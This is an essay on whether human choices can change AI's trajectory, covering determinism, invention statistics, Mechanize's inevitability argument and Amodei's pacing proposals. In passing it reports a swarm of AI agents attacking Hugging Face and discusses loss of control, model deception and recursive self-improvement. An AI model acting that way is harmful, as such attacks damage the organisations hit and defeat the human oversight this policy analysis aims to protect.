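# Can human choices change the course of AI? Theories of change in AI safety that rest on agency

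## What it means to say that choices shape AI

AI safety is the field of research and policy that tries to keep artificial intelligence from causing serious harm. Many people in the field draft laws, write safety policies for companies, test new models, or organise petitions and protests. They assume, though they seldom say so, that the trajectory of AI is not yet settled. Trajectory here means whether a given capability gets built, when, in what form, by whom and under what rules. Other people think that competition and the logic of invention have already settled most of this, and that a law or a protest can change only the details.

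The disagreement is mostly about which features of AI anyone can change, by how much, and compared with what. Very little of it is about free will, though it can sound that way. Someone who thinks that every human decision has prior causes can still campaign for a law, and a firm believer in free will might think that no company could stop advanced AI from arriving.

### From an action to a result

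A theory of change is an account of the steps by which someone expects an action to lead to an intended result. For example, a small advocacy group might want a law that requires frontier developers, the companies that train the most capable AI models of their time, to let outside experts test each new model before release. The group's ultimate goal is fewer catastrophes, which is several steps beyond passing a law. Its theory might look like this:

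| Step | What has to be true for the step to work |
|---|---|
| The group briefs legislators, and some of them introduce a bill | Legislators lack information or political cover, and are not simply opposed |
| The legislature passes the bill with the testing duty intact | Lobbying by companies does not hollow the bill out |
| Outside experts test a new model and find a dangerous capability | The tests can detect the danger, and the developer hands over the model it means to release |
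| The regulator holds up the release until the developer fixes the fault | The regulator has the legal power and the staff, and a fix exists |
| Fewer people come to harm | The harm would have come from that release, and not from a stolen copy, from use inside the company or from a rival abroad |

The group will probably spend most of its time on the top row, but the assumption most likely to make the plan fail may be in the bottom row. Long chains are also fragile. If each of the five steps has a 70% chance of working when the previous step has worked, the whole chain has about a 17% chance of working (0.7⁵). Raising one step's chance from 70% to 90% increases the total only to about 22%.

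Plans with this structure call for checking along the way. The technology researcher danah boyd argues for this in *We Need an Interventionist Mindset* (2025), which contrasts "solutions" with "interventions". A doctor who intervenes picks a treatment under uncertainty, watches for side effects, finds out whether it worked and adjusts. In an earlier essay, *Resisting Deterministic Thinking* (2024), boyd describes new technologies and new laws as making some futures more likely and others less likely without fixing any of them. boyd also rejects the opposite extreme, the idea that any future is possible.

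One of boyd's cases shows how people can follow a safety rule and still not get the protection it was meant to provide. In the 1970s the US Congress approved autopilot for aviation but required pilots to stay in the cockpit so they could take over in an emergency. Everyone complied, but the rule only worked if pilots kept their flying skills. According to boyd, they lost practice, and when the machine failed they mostly absorbed the blame. boyd gives no accident figures, so the case is better as an illustration than as evidence. The same worry applies to proposals that put a human "in the loop" of an AI system without the training or authority to overrule it.

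### Five things a choice might change

The most ambitious plans are meant to influence whether a capability gets built at all. They call for restraint, a decision to delay, limit or forgo a technology that people could pursue. More modest plans are meant to change when a capability arrives. Pacing, for instance, means slowing capability gains so that safety work can keep up, without stopping development.

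People can also choose what form AI takes. A company might build a system that only answers questions or one that acts on its own for days, and it might publish the model for anyone to download or keep it on its own servers. The builder could be a private company, a government or a group of allied states, and it could be careful or reckless. Any builder works under rules about testing, liability and permitted uses, which legislatures and courts can rewrite after the technology exists.

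History offers some evidence that people can shape the form a technology takes. boyd borrows the example of the bicycle from scholars who study how societies settle on a technology. Early bicycles came in many designs. Two wheels of equal size with a forward-facing rider in the middle became the standard because competing groups fought over the design and one vision won. The other designs then became marginal. The scholars call this process "closure", and boyd thinks AI has not reached it yet. The example is good evidence that a technology's design can go more than one way, but it gives no reason to think that anyone could have prevented the bicycle.

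Matthijs Maas draws on much older examples in *No True Scotland*, an essay on the history of technology and its lessons for AI. Pacific islanders navigated with stick charts, and Cahokia grew into a complex and dominant hierarchical society without a writing system. Maas argues that critics have no principled reason to dismiss these cases merely because the societies were premodern, though he leaves open how much weight each case deserves. But a society that never adopted writing may not have decided against it. These cases show that technology can develop along different paths, but not that anyone chose the path, which a theory of change based on agency would also need to show.

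People can therefore believe that human choices can change some of the five and not the rest. An engineer who thinks very capable AI will come regardless may join a developer because she thinks it matters who builds it first. A lawyer may think no one can change the capability, the date or the builder, and still work on liability rules. The five also affect one another. A three-year delay can change which country leads, and strict rules in one place can move the work to another.

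### Determinism, fatalism and the lazy argument

In the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry *Causal Determinism*, Carl Hoefer defines causal determinism roughly as the thesis that, given the way things are at one time, the laws of nature fix everything that happens afterwards. He distinguishes this from predictability. A fully determined world could still be impossible for anyone inside it to predict, because tiny differences in starting conditions can grow into large ones.

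Technological determinism is the thesis that technology develops by its own logic and largely determines how society changes. A person can accept the claim about how technology develops without accepting the claim about its effects, or the reverse. Smith (1994), in *Does Technology Drive History?*, credits Karl Marx with launching the modern debate through his remark that the hand-mill gives a society with feudal lords and the steam-mill one with industrial capitalists. Determinist arguments about AI usually rely on race dynamics, the pressure on each competitor to take risks because rivals may gain if it does not.

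Fatalism is the view that the outcome will be the same whatever anyone does. Hoefer notes that fatalists traditionally base this view on the will of the gods, divine foreknowledge or some purpose built into the universe, rather than on ordinary cause and effect. Causal determinism therefore does not lead to fatalism. Even in a determined world, a safety law may prevent a disaster that would happen without it.

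Writers do not use "fatalism" and "determinism" consistently. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Fatalism* (2002) defines fatalism as the view that we are powerless to do anything other than what we actually do, which is a claim about freedom more than about outcomes. boyd uses "determinism" for any confident "if x, then y", including both the promise that social media will connect the world and the warning that it will destroy democracy.

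Ancient philosophers worked out the difference between determinism and fatalism through a puzzle called the lazy argument. Cicero states it in *de Fato* (44 BC) using the example of a sick man. The man is fated either to recover or not to recover, and whichever is fated will happen whether or not he sees a doctor, so there is no point in calling one. A modern version would be that AI will either end in catastrophe or not, so safety work is either futile or unnecessary.

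Chrysippus, a Stoic, believed that fate governs everything but still rejected the argument. He objected to the phrase "whether or not". He held that some outcomes will come about no matter what anyone does, while others are tied to the actions that produce them. If Laius is fated to father Oedipus, he is also fated to sleep with his wife, so it would be absurd to say that he will have the son whether or not he sleeps with her. In the same way, the patient's recovery may be "co-fated" with his visit to the doctor, so that fate brings about the recovery through the visit.

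Cicero's own example of a simple outcome is that Socrates will die on a particular day. O'Keefe, in his 2024 notes to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry *Ancient Theories of Freedom and Determinism*, calls this inapt because the day of a man's death depends on what he does. A better example is that a mortal will die at some point. In the entry itself, O'Keefe points out that "if I don't seek treatment, I will die" can be true even if causes have already determined that the patient will recover.

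Carneades, a later sceptic, objected that if an unbroken chain of earlier causes produces every action, then nothing is in our power, including the decision to call the doctor. The Stoics did deny that the patient is free to choose between calling and not calling. So Chrysippus's reply does not solve the problem of freedom, and he would himself count as a fatalist on the 2002 definition. But he does show that an action can be both determined and effective, and a theory of change only requires that actions be effective.

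His distinction applies to AI better than his metaphysics does, because it replaces a general mood with a factual question about which features of the technology are simple and which are joined to what people do. The answer can depend on whose actions we consider. Suppose five companies could each build some system. If one abstains, another will still build it, perhaps a little later, but if all five abstain, it may never be built. The system's arrival therefore looks nearly simple when we consider one company's choice, but joined to what the five do together.

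The Stoics also compared a human being to a dog tied to a moving cart, which can trot along or be dragged. On one reading, the destination is fixed and the dog can affect only how it gets there. O'Keefe thinks this is probably a misreading of Chrysippus, but it fairly describes how many people think about AI. They regard the arrival of very capable systems as certain, but the form those systems take and the rules for them as negotiable.

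### Measuring what a choice changed

Saying that an action made a difference means comparing what happened with a counterfactual, which is what would have happened without the action. Nobody observes the counterfactual, so every claim of influence contains an estimate. Tractability is how much an outcome changes for a given amount of effort. Contingency is the degree to which an outcome depended on particular choices or accidents and would not have happened anyway. Persistence is how long a change lasts.

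The philosopher William MacAskill combined contingency and persistence with a third quantity in his 2022 book *What We Owe the Future*, and MacAskill, Thomas and Vallinder (2022), in *The Significance, Persistence, Contingency Framework*, gave the idea a more formal treatment. Significance is the average value that some state of affairs adds per unit of time. The long-term value of bringing it about is then

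value = significance × persistence × contingency

where contingency is the share of the duration that would not have occurred otherwise. Suppose a campaign wins a safety rule that stays in force for 20 years, and suppose that without the campaign the legislature would have passed the same rule five years later and kept it until the same date. Fifteen of the 20 years would have happened anyway. Contingency is 5/20, or 25%, and the campaign earns credit for five years of the rule's benefits. MacAskill and colleagues present the scheme as a heuristic that suits some decisions and not others, and they show how to combine it with an older method that ranks problems by importance, tractability and neglectedness.

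The framework's contingency criterion is contentious. MacAskill's longest historical example is the abolition of slavery, which he thinks might never have happened without the early abolitionists. In a 2023 review, *William MacAskill, What We Owe The Future*, Michael Plant doubts this because other rights movements suggest that many people tend to reach the same ideas at around the same time. Even if the abolitionists ended slavery 300 years early, which Plant considers generous, that is a short time for a book about the next million years. He finds no example in the book that convincingly meets all three criteria. This is a serious objection to claims about the very distant future. Most plans for AI can succeed on a far smaller scale, since a rule that arrives five years early may cover the most dangerous years.

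If the effects of a choice persist, they may become locked in, meaning very hard to reverse. The QWERTY keyboard is the usual example of a technical standard that survived because it came first. MacAskill said in an August 2022 interview with 80,000 Hours, a careers organisation he co-founded, that he had looked for plausible cases of technological lock-in and found approximately none. He reasoned that people who were going to type for a million years would eventually switch to a better layout. He expected lasting influence to come from preventing extinction or collapse and from shaping the values that guide later societies. If he is right, habit alone will not make an early design decision in AI last.

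### A worked example

The numbers that follow are invented for illustration. A group campaigns for a safety rule. Without the campaign the rule has a 30% chance of passing, and with it 35%. If the rule passes, the chance of an AI disaster over some fixed period falls from 10% to 8%. The overall chance of disaster is then:

- without the campaign: 0.30 × 8% + 0.70 × 10% = 9.4%
- with the campaign: 0.35 × 8% + 0.65 × 10% = 9.3%

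The campaign lowers the risk by 0.1 percentage points, or one chance in a thousand. Multiplying the five-point gain in the rule's chances by the two-point cut in risk gives the same figure more quickly. Whether 0.1 points is a lot depends on how bad the disaster would be. If it would kill a million people, the campaign saves 1,000 lives on average, although in 999 cases out of 1,000 it makes no difference to whether the disaster happens.

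If half of the dangerous work moves to a country without the rule and remains just as dangerous, the rule cuts the risk by one point instead of two, and the campaign's effect halves to 0.05 points. If the work is done less carefully there, the benefit shrinks further. Once that lack of care adds more than one point of risk, the rule does net harm, and so does a campaign that makes it more likely to pass.

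Sceptics about agency dispute different parts of this calculation. Someone who thinks that industry money decides what legislatures do will put the five-point gain near zero. Someone who thinks that rivals will build whatever the rule forbids will put the two-point cut near zero. Either would remove nearly all of the effect, so a defender of the campaign has to justify both estimates. She also has to compare the campaign with other uses of the money. If spending the same amount on technical research would have bought a 0.2-point reduction, that would have been the better choice, even though the campaign did some good.

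## The view that AI's course is largely fixed

Some people think that rivals will build whatever a law forbids, and a few of them conclude that AI's course is almost entirely fixed. In October 2025 the founders of Mechanize, a company whose stated aim is to fully automate the economy, argued bluntly for this view in *The future of AI is already written* (Barnett, Besiroglu and Erdil, 2025). They argue that no one can really choose between AI agents that replace workers and AI tools that only assist them, because the agents will be far more useful and so will be built. The only choice left, in their view, is whether to speed up the agents' arrival or wait for someone else to build them.

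### Mechanize's argument

Barnett and colleagues claim that humanity will develop roughly the same technologies, in roughly the same order and in roughly the same way, whatever anyone chooses now. They compare humanity to a stream running down into a valley, whereas people often picture it as a ship's captain who picks a destination and steers around storms. In their view, people can ban one technology and promote another, but these efforts only delay the stream on its way to the valley floor.

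Their first argument is that inventions depend on earlier inventions. Nobody could build a telescope before learning to grind lenses. Inventors therefore work their way through a "tech tree" that nobody designed. If so, people working independently should make the same invention at about the same time, and they often do. In 1876, lawyers for Alexander Graham Bell and Elisha Gray filed papers for nearly identical telephones on the same day. In 1886, Charles Martin Hall in the United States and Paul Héroult in France independently found the same way to smelt aluminium. They see the same pattern in AI. They infer from Nvidia's revenue that enough computing power to train a model like GPT-4 first became available around 2020, and OpenAI trained GPT-4 in 2022.

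They argue that isolated societies also converge. When Hernán Cortés reached Mexico in 1519, the Aztecs and the Spanish had been developing separately for over 10,000 years, yet both had irrigated farms, street grids, currency, tax bureaucracies and standing armies.

The second argument is that attempts to prevent a technology fail when it quickly gives its adopters an overwhelming economic or military advantage. The authors acknowledge that many countries have restricted nuclear power, but they reply that coal, gas and hydroelectricity do much the same job at a similar price. Nuclear weapons had no such substitute, and several states built them despite international efforts to stop their spread. Human cloning looks like a better counterexample, and the authors partly concede it. They add that cloning would take decades or centuries to give anyone a competitive advantage, so one generation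 of abstaining is weak evidence against their view.

They then argue that AI fits the rule because a machine could in principle perform any task, so a country that refused AI would fall far behind. Their example of the advantage of full automation is cleaning. A person with a better vacuum cleaner still has to be in the room, whereas a thousand robots could clean a thousand rooms with nobody there. They conclude that firms that replace people will outcompete firms that equip them, and that this will eventually happen in nearly every job. They welcome this, mainly because they expect it to bring cures and much longer lives.

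Barnett and colleagues' conclusion is weaker than their opening claim. They conclude only that we seem unable to forgo a powerful technology altogether, and allow that people may be able to delay it or regulate its use. Someone could accept all of that and still campaign for a ten-year delay. The cleaning example also gives a good reason to expect robots to take over cleaning once they work well and cost little, but it leaves open when that will be and whether the law will let them into every room.

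### How often inventors arrive together

The evidence from independent invention predates AI. In 1922 the sociologists William Ogburn and Dorothy Thomas listed 148 inventions that several people had made independently at about the same time. According to AcaWiki's summary of their paper, *Are Inventions Inevitable?*, they concluded that an invention is inevitable once its preconditions are in place, though nobody can know it in advance. The technology writer Kevin Kelly (2010) reports that they searched biographies, letters and notebooks for cases between 1420 and 1901. Some entries were weak evidence of independence. For the steamboat they named five men, each with a claim to be its exclusive inventor, which shows that several people worked on steamboats but not that they did so without knowing about one another.

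In *Resistance to the Systematic Study of Multiple Discoveries in Science* (1963), the sociologist Robert Merton used a broader definition of "multiples" that included both simultaneous discoveries and cases where a scientist unknowingly repeated something found years before. He had already proposed in 1961 that all scientific discoveries are in principle multiples, including those on record only once. One of his reasons, according to *Classics in Historiography of Science*, was that many of Henry Cavendish's discoveries were still unknown when he died, and other scientists later made them independently.

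Mechanize's founders quote Merton's remark that one-off discoveries are the cases that need explaining, but they leave out a condition he attached to the idea. Merton noted that historians usually know who solved a problem but not how many others tried and failed, so nobody knows how many competent people must work on a problem before a solution within a given time becomes likely. He warned that if funders cut that number far enough, the discovery "may become anything but inevitable", at least for a while. He was addressing officials who wanted to save money by funding only one team per problem, but his argument applies just as well to anyone who wants to slow a field down.

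Another weakness of lists of examples is that they don't show how often independent discovery occurs. In *How common is independent discovery?*, Clancy looks for a rate in studies that start from a whole population of projects. In 1966, Hagstrom asked academics whether a competitor had beaten them to a result. Hill and Stein used a database in which biologists register protein structures before publication, so that parallel work shows up. Ganguli, Lin and Reynolds counted official disputes over who had invented something first. For *How Common Is Multiple Invention?* (2025), the writer Brian Potter instead took about 190 inventions from Wikipedia's timeline of historic inventions and searched the record of each for other inventors.

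| Researchers | What they examined | What counted as a case | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hagstrom | Projects of 1,947 academics, 1966 | Someone else got there first | About 2.5% per project, on Clancy's estimate |
| Hill and Stein | Protein structures, 1999–2017 | Separate teams worked on closely related proteins | 2.9% |
| Ganguli, Lin and Reynolds | US patents, decisions from 1998–2014 | A dispute over who invented first | About 0.02% |
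| Potter | 190 historic inventions, 1800–1970 | A workable description, a serious attempt or a success by someone else | 55% |
| Potter | The same 190 | Another success or near-success | 38% |

Potter's wider category is broad enough to include the transistor, because Julius Lilienfeld patented a similar idea in 1926, although he probably never built one and could hardly have made it work with the materials of the time. Potter excluded plain copying, such as Thomas Hancock's process for vulcanising rubber, since Hancock seems to have started from a sample of Charles Goodyear's rubber.

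The gap between 3% and 55% comes largely from what the researchers sampled. Most papers and patents matter little and attract few competitors, while Potter looked only at inventions that became famous. Clancy shows how much this matters for the question of whether someone else would have made a discovery anyway. If the chance that another person publishes an idea is *p* each year, the chance that nobody does so in 20 years is

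(1 − *p*)²⁰

With *p* at 2–3%, an ordinary idea has a 54–67% chance of staying undiscovered for two decades. With *p* at 10%, which Clancy uses to illustrate an important idea, the chance falls to 12%. He concludes that human knowledge is robust in its major ideas but not in its minor ones.

There is some historical evidence for fragile branches. During the First World War, scientists on each side lost most of their access to the other side's journals, and Iaria, Schwarz and Waldinger found that the subjects of their papers became less similar. The Cold War separated American and Soviet mathematicians for much longer. Clancy cites the Harvard mathematician Persi Diaconis, who had been stuck on a problem for 20 years when he learned that Soviet colleagues had done a lot of work on such problems.

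Very capable AI probably belongs to the trunk. Its value is obvious in advance and many people are trying to build it, and independent discovery is common under those conditions. If one company had never existed, another would probably have built similar systems before long. But training the most capable models costs so much that only a few companies can attempt it, so Merton's question about numbers is still open. Like any list of inventions, Potter's sample also contains only things that somebody made, so it can't show how often many people could have built a technology and nobody did.

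### Competition as the mechanism

Independent discovery may explain why inventions arrive, but a determinist also needs to explain why societies adopt technologies that many of their members dislike. The political scientist Allan Dafoe offered an answer in 2015. He thought scholars mostly used "technological determinism" as an insult, and he wanted to recover the reasonable claims behind it. He treated determinism's two claims, about how technology develops and about its effects, as matters of degree.

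His mechanism, military-economic adaptationism, works by selection. In an invented example, the rulers of ten neighbouring kingdoms all dislike guns, because guns would weaken their nobles. One king adopts them anyway. His neighbours can copy him, form an alliance against him or lose land. A century later, most of the surviving kingdoms have guns and weaker nobles, although nine of the ten rulers never wanted either. This result does not require anyone to be greedy or short-sighted, and persuading most of the rulers that guns are bad would not have changed it. Firms that refuse a cheaper way of working can likewise lose out to competitors.

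Dafoe did not think this made every technology inevitable. He thought determinists and their critics could both be right, depending above all on the scale they consider. Over centuries of competition among many states, selection has time to remove states that hold out. For a single company or a single decade, the particular choices of designers, customers and officials explain much more. Most people who work on AI safety care about the next decade or two, which a theory about centuries leaves fairly open.

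The mechanism also depends on the amount of competition, which people can sometimes change. The AI researcher Jan Kulveit raises this objection to Mechanize in *Jan Kulveit's Shortform*. He accepts that humanity is not very coordinated, but he thinks it is becoming more so, and that a civilisation able to act on its intentions could navigate the tech tree. That trend is hard to measure, but his logical point is sound. Whether the outcome for the ten kingdoms was fixed depends on whether they could have made and enforced a treaty.

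### What a fixed destination leaves open

Luke Drago, who co-founded the AI company Workshop Labs, answered Mechanize later the same month in *Technocalvinism*. The title refers to Mechanize's position, which Drago names after John Calvin's doctrine that God has decided in advance who is saved and who is damned. Drago agrees that inventions depend on earlier ones, and that different people often reach the same invention at about the same time. But he argues that people can still choose what to work on next. For example, nothing in the tech tree requires tools for breaking into computers to arrive before tools for defending them.

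Drago also disputes the history. Barnett and colleagues list the wheel among the inventions on which separate civilisations converged, but the Aztecs put wheels on toys and never used them for transport. He doubts the usual explanation, that they had no suitable draught animals, because people can push carts and because the Incas had llamas but loaded goods onto the animals' backs. He adds that large parts of Africa, Asia and the Americas never developed a centralised state because they lacked the kind of competition that produced states elsewhere.

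These examples refute the claim that everyone builds the same things in the same order, but they are weaker evidence against Dafoe's version. Drago's own explanation for societies without states, a lack of competition, is what adaptationism would predict. A determinist could also say that isolation protected the Aztecs' way of doing things until that isolation ended in 1519. The leading AI companies, by contrast, watch one another closely.

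Drago is more persuasive when he says that nothing could prove Mechanize wrong. If people give up a technology, a determinist can say that its advantages were not decisive. If they adopt it 100 years late, he can say that they only delayed the inevitable. To make the theory testable, its defenders would have to say beforehand which technologies are decisive and how long anyone could resist adopting them. Mechanize's founders name one such technology, full automation, but they give no date.

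Drago may overstate the effect of individual choices. He argues that a few of them brought advanced AI decades closer, including Google's publication of the transformer, the design behind modern language models, and OpenAI's start as a non-profit funded by donors who expected no return. If enough computing power for GPT-4 only existed from about 2020, as Mechanize's founders estimate, no decision about software alone could have produced it in 2005. Choices like these could still have moved its date by several years. They could have moved the dates of later systems by more, since the success of ChatGPT brought in money for far more computing power.

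Scholars of the social construction of technology, the school behind the bicycle example boyd uses, would question the idea that societies simply settle on the most efficient design. They argue that different groups want different things from a machine, so "efficient" means little until someone says what the machine is for and whose wishes count. A hotel manager who wants a thousand clean rooms may be happy with robots, while a patient in a care home may want the person who cleans the room to stop and talk. Some critics make the simpler objection that demand comes first. EBSCO's reference article *Technological determinism* includes this argument, with the example that companies develop drugs because people want treatments. This does little to weaken Mechanize's argument, which already includes demand. The harder question is whose demand wins, and that depends partly on laws on labour, safety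 and ownership.

Ownership matters even to someone who accepts Mechanize's whole forecast. Drago quotes an article from earlier in 2025 in which Barnett guessed that human wages had a one in three chance of falling below subsistence level within 20 years, and a two in three chance within 100. Mechanize answers that people could live on investments, government support or charity, and that rich countries already redistribute income on a large scale. Drago finds this too trusting, because governments may lose interest in people whose work they no longer need. Whoever is right, citizens could live very differently in two fully automated economies, and the stream metaphor doesn't help us predict which one we would get.

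### Whether claims of inevitability fulfil themselves

Barnett and colleagues end their essay by inviting software engineers to help "accelerate the inevitable". Drago thinks this recruiting aim explains the rest of the essay. Few people can advance the most capable AI, so companies compete hard for them, and an engineer with moral doubts will find it easier to join if she thinks the result will be the same without her. Drago also has an interest, since he wants talented people to build the kind of AI his company works on, but neither side's interest is evidence of who is right.

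Drago also accuses the determinists of inconsistency. Marx called the revolution a law of history and then wrote a pamphlet to start it, and Drago argues that people who thought their cause inevitable would not need to do anything. This is the lazy argument again, and Chrysippus's reply works here too: the revolution might be certain to come partly because people would write pamphlets. Mechanize's founders openly want to bring the date forward, which is consistent with thinking the event itself is certain.

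Effective accelerationism, an online movement that began in 2022, campaigns for faster technological progress. Some of its founders also say that the laws of thermodynamics favour the growth of intelligence. The movement could be right that this growth is coming and still have a reason to campaign, because campaigning might affect how fast it comes.

The more serious worry is that a forecast may help cause what it predicts. If every government expects its rivals to build a technology, each has a reason to fund it, and each can point to the others' spending as proof. The standard example is Moore's law. In 1965 the engineer Gordon Moore observed that the number of components on a chip was doubling every year, and in 1975 he revised the period to two years. Chipmakers and their suppliers came to treat the trend as a timetable. A supplier that expected everyone else to be ready for the next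 generation of chips had to be ready too, and industry roadmaps set out what each generation would need.

Moore's law is good evidence that shared expectations can coordinate an industry, but weaker evidence that they created the trend. Smaller components made chips cheaper and more powerful, so firms would have had a strong reason to shrink them anyway, and nobody can observe how fast they would have done it. Progress slowed when the physics became harder, even though everyone knew the target. This suggests that believing AI progress is inevitable can speed up work that is already possible and profitable, but could hardly make an unworkable technology work.

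The sense that a technology is unavoidable also has social causes. Dotson (2015), in the journal *Engaging Science, Technology, and Society*, studies how such beliefs form and extends the analysis to "permissionless innovation", the doctrine that inventors should not need approval in advance. But the belief that AI is unstoppable can have social causes and still be true.

Critics of AI tell deterministic stories too. boyd's examples include warnings of ruin as well as promises of progress. Drago and a co-author have argued that once powerful people have AI that can do everyone's work, they will lose their reasons to invest in the public. Drago allows exceptions, mostly where citizens can credibly challenge the state, but the main claim is that a technology leads directly to a social outcome. Such a warning may lead people to organise, or it may persuade them that there is no point.

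To tell a self-fulfilling forecast from one that is simply accurate, it would help to find a time when people stopped believing in a technology while its real prospects stayed the same. The "AI winters" of the 1970s and late 1980s come fairly close. Funders lost faith in AI and cut funding, work slowed, and the field later recovered. But AI systems had also performed worse than their builders had promised, so it is hard to say how much of the slowdown came from the loss of faith.

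## The view that developers can steer AI while building it

Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, thinks that very capable AI is coming whatever anyone does, but that its builders will largely decide how dangerous it is. In *The Adolescence of Technology* (January 2026), he called the belief that doom is inevitable false and self-fulfilling. He developed the alternative in two more essays that year, *We Must Pace the Frontier* (September 2026) and *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (November 2026).

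In the November essay, Amodei thinks a great deal depends on how AI is built, because many companies and states can build powerful AI. He rejects the idea that building it is like rolling dice with a fixed chance of disaster. Whether a criminal can use a model to make a biological weapon depends on the developer's safeguards and how well it tested them. Whether people lose control of a model depends on how carefully the developer trains it, how well researchers can see what is happening inside it, and whether the company will hold it back when something looks wrong. He says people can make the risks "very small" with the right choices.

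Amodei treats the capability itself as close to settled, out of the five things a choice might change. He thinks choices can still change the form of AI, who builds it and the rules for it, and since September 2026 he has also argued for changing its timing.

### The race to the top

Amodei's theory of change for Anthropic is the race to the top, in which a developer tries to get rivals to copy its safety practices by following them and competing successfully. He distinguishes this from rushing to build safe AI before someone else builds unsafe AI. He claims that the total risk from AI, including the risk from other companies' models, is lower than it would be if Anthropic did not exist.

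The developer has to stay at or near the frontier, because rivals have little reason to copy a company that is losing. Amodei thinks the method works best for the leader but still works to some extent for a company further back. Anthropic has kept up. It listed its shares on 19 November 2026 in the largest initial public offering on record, which raised $81 billion, according to an Associated Press report carried by WPXI. The company's caution has not stopped it from keeping up, and it might have kept up while being much more cautious. Amodei says Anthropic has often given up revenue or a large part of its lead for the sake of its mission. To check that, an outsider would need to see the decisions and what the company gave up in each.

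The practice also has to burden the company that adopts it, since an easy one would probably spread without anyone's example. In September 2026 Anthropic promised to let outside evaluators work inside the company. They were to have desks, badges, company computers and permissions like those of its internal risk-assessment teams, according to Infobae's *El CEO de Anthropic escribió lo mismo que el investigador que renunció* (2026). They could publish without Anthropic's editorial control, and Anthropic could remove sensitive information but not findings that were merely unfavourable. The value of such a promise depends on whether the company keeps it once it becomes inconvenient. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, who answered Amodei's second essay in December 2026, thought this one had been kept only in part. He praised the companies for letting evaluators in, but said they were not giving full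 employee-like access because they had intellectual property to protect.

Amodei's evidence that good practices attract people comes from hiring. He writes that Anthropic has recruited thousands of candidates, many of whom came because of some responsible practice. When candidates accept, he asks them to tell the companies they turned down that they chose Anthropic because of that practice. Once a few have done this, he says, the other companies almost always become much more interested in the practice. He says customers and the media sometimes have a similar effect, and he compares the process to Adam Smith's invisible hand because nobody has to organise it.

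The story is plausible, since rivals compete for the same few people. But the recruits pass on the message because their new boss asked them to. Mowshowitz likes the dynamic but worries that candidates will cite X to show that they fit Anthropic's culture, which would mislead rivals about how much X matters. A rival might adopt X anyway, so exaggeration could keep the race going for a while, but the effect would fade if the rival kept losing as many candidates as before. Better evidence would show whether candidates chose Anthropic more often after it adopted a practice, and whether rivals were quicker to adopt the practices that recruits had mentioned than others.

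Rival developers sometimes copy one another. Financial Express' *‘We must slow the pace’* (2026) reports that on 12 September 2026, the day Amodei published his first essay on pacing, OpenAI's chief executive Sam Altman called the evaluators "a great idea" and said OpenAI would do the same. Elon Musk, who runs xAI, wrote "Dario is right", but Outlook India's *Why AI’s Frontier Leaders Are Warning About The Race They Started* notes that he did not outline any policy.

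The timing suggests that Altman was responding to Amodei. But Altman also said that pacing had been a main topic at OpenAI for weeks, and OpenAI had reasons of its own, since a swarm of its AI agents had attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, that summer. Companies with the same problem may arrive at the same remedy independently, much as inventors do. Deciding how much credit Anthropic deserves would require estimating when OpenAI would have let evaluators in without Anthropic's example.

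Even if most rivals copy a practice, one that refuses can undo much of the benefit. According to InfoCom's *Ο επικεφαλής της Anthropic προτείνει όρια στην εκπαίδευση μοντέλων* (2026), Amodei argues that a single company going back on its voluntary commitments is enough to endanger the public. The race to the top therefore needs to lead to legislation. For that to happen, legislators would have to require a practice partly because a company had shown it was workable, and then enforce it against companies that never wanted it.

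So far the American evidence is thin. Stanton (2026), in *Anthropic CEO names 5 principles for AI rules as Democrats eye oversight*, describes federal legislation as largely stalled, though Democrats were due to take control of both houses of Congress in January 2027. Terry (2026), in *Dario Amodei Again Urges Congress to Regulate AI*, reports little enthusiasm for Amodei's proposals outside Anthropic. Amodei expects politics to be slow, and *Policy on the AI Exponential* compares political institutions to Treebeard, Tolkien's talking tree, who needs a whole day to say hello. He therefore wants companies to agree on voluntary standards while legislators work (The Indian Express, *Anthropic co-founder’s 3 steps to pace AI development*).

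### Five principles for a law

Amodei's demands on government grew during 2026. In January he thought regulation should start with a law requiring companies to be open about their safety practices, as SiliconANGLE (2026) reported. By November he wanted the government to be able to stop a company from training a model. Michael Parekh, who writes a newsletter on the AI industry, goes through the proposals in *AI: Dario’s ‘Pacing 2.0’* (2026) and *AI: Pacing 2.0* (2026). The proposals would apply only to companies at or near the frontier.

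| Principle | What the law would require |
|---|---|
| Risk assessment | Companies assess each frontier model when they begin to train it or use it internally, as well as before release, and disclose serious incidents |
| Testing and auditing | Government agencies, or organisations they license, test models for biological, cyber, loss-of-control and national security risks, and the government can block a release or a training run |
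| Embedded evaluators | Outsiders with employee-like access check that safety practices work as the company describes them |
| Speed limit | Companies wait, possibly for 60 to 90 days, before they use a significantly more capable model to help build its successors |
| Capability thresholds | An agency blocks the training or use of models that reach certain levels of capability without matching gains in safety and security |

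The rules cover internal models, not just released ones, because, as Parekh explains, a model inside a company can go wrong or be stolen as easily as one on the market.

The speed limit targets recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems help build more capable AI systems that then speed up the next round. A compulsory wait limits the number of rounds, however fast the AI works. With a 90-day wait, a company could complete at most about four rounds a year, and with a 60-day wait about six. The 14-day wait Anthropic is trying on itself would allow 26, so it would hardly slow a company that still needs months to train each model. During a wait of any length, the company could also keep using its older models for research.

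In September, Amodei suggested two methods for the capability thresholds: limiting the computing power that companies use to make models more capable, or blocking models whose safeguards have not kept up. Parekh writes that Amodei now prefers the second because it rewards companies for making their models safer, not just slowing them down. Parekh thinks the thresholds and the testing rule together come close to a licence to train, since an agency could stop a training run without showing that anyone was in immediate danger. Amodei asks for a defined administrative process so that officials do not make these decisions arbitrarily or in secret.

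Mowshowitz supports risk assessments and testing but doubts that they would constrain companies much. He doesn't see how to specify a risk report that a company like xAI or Meta couldn't easily game. He says Anthropic itself wrote one safety framework to comply with SB 53, a 2025 California law, but actually works by a separate scaling policy. The major companies already test their models before release, so requiring tests would change little unless a bad result had consequences. The power to block a training run would provide those consequences if the law also defined failure and required someone outside the company to judge whether a model had failed.

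Amodei also wants any federal law to be mainly a floor, so that states could pass stricter rules. He wants companies that comply with the law to remain liable for harm they cause by failing to take reasonable care. Mowshowitz agrees with him on both points.

### Why Amodei rejects a pause but accepts pacing

When people proposed pausing AI in 2023, Amodei thought a pause made little sense because he could not see what anyone would do with the extra time. The models of that period could not act coherently in the world or deceive people to any significant degree. He compares studying their alignment (how far they act as people intend) to studying human psychology by experimenting on bacteria.

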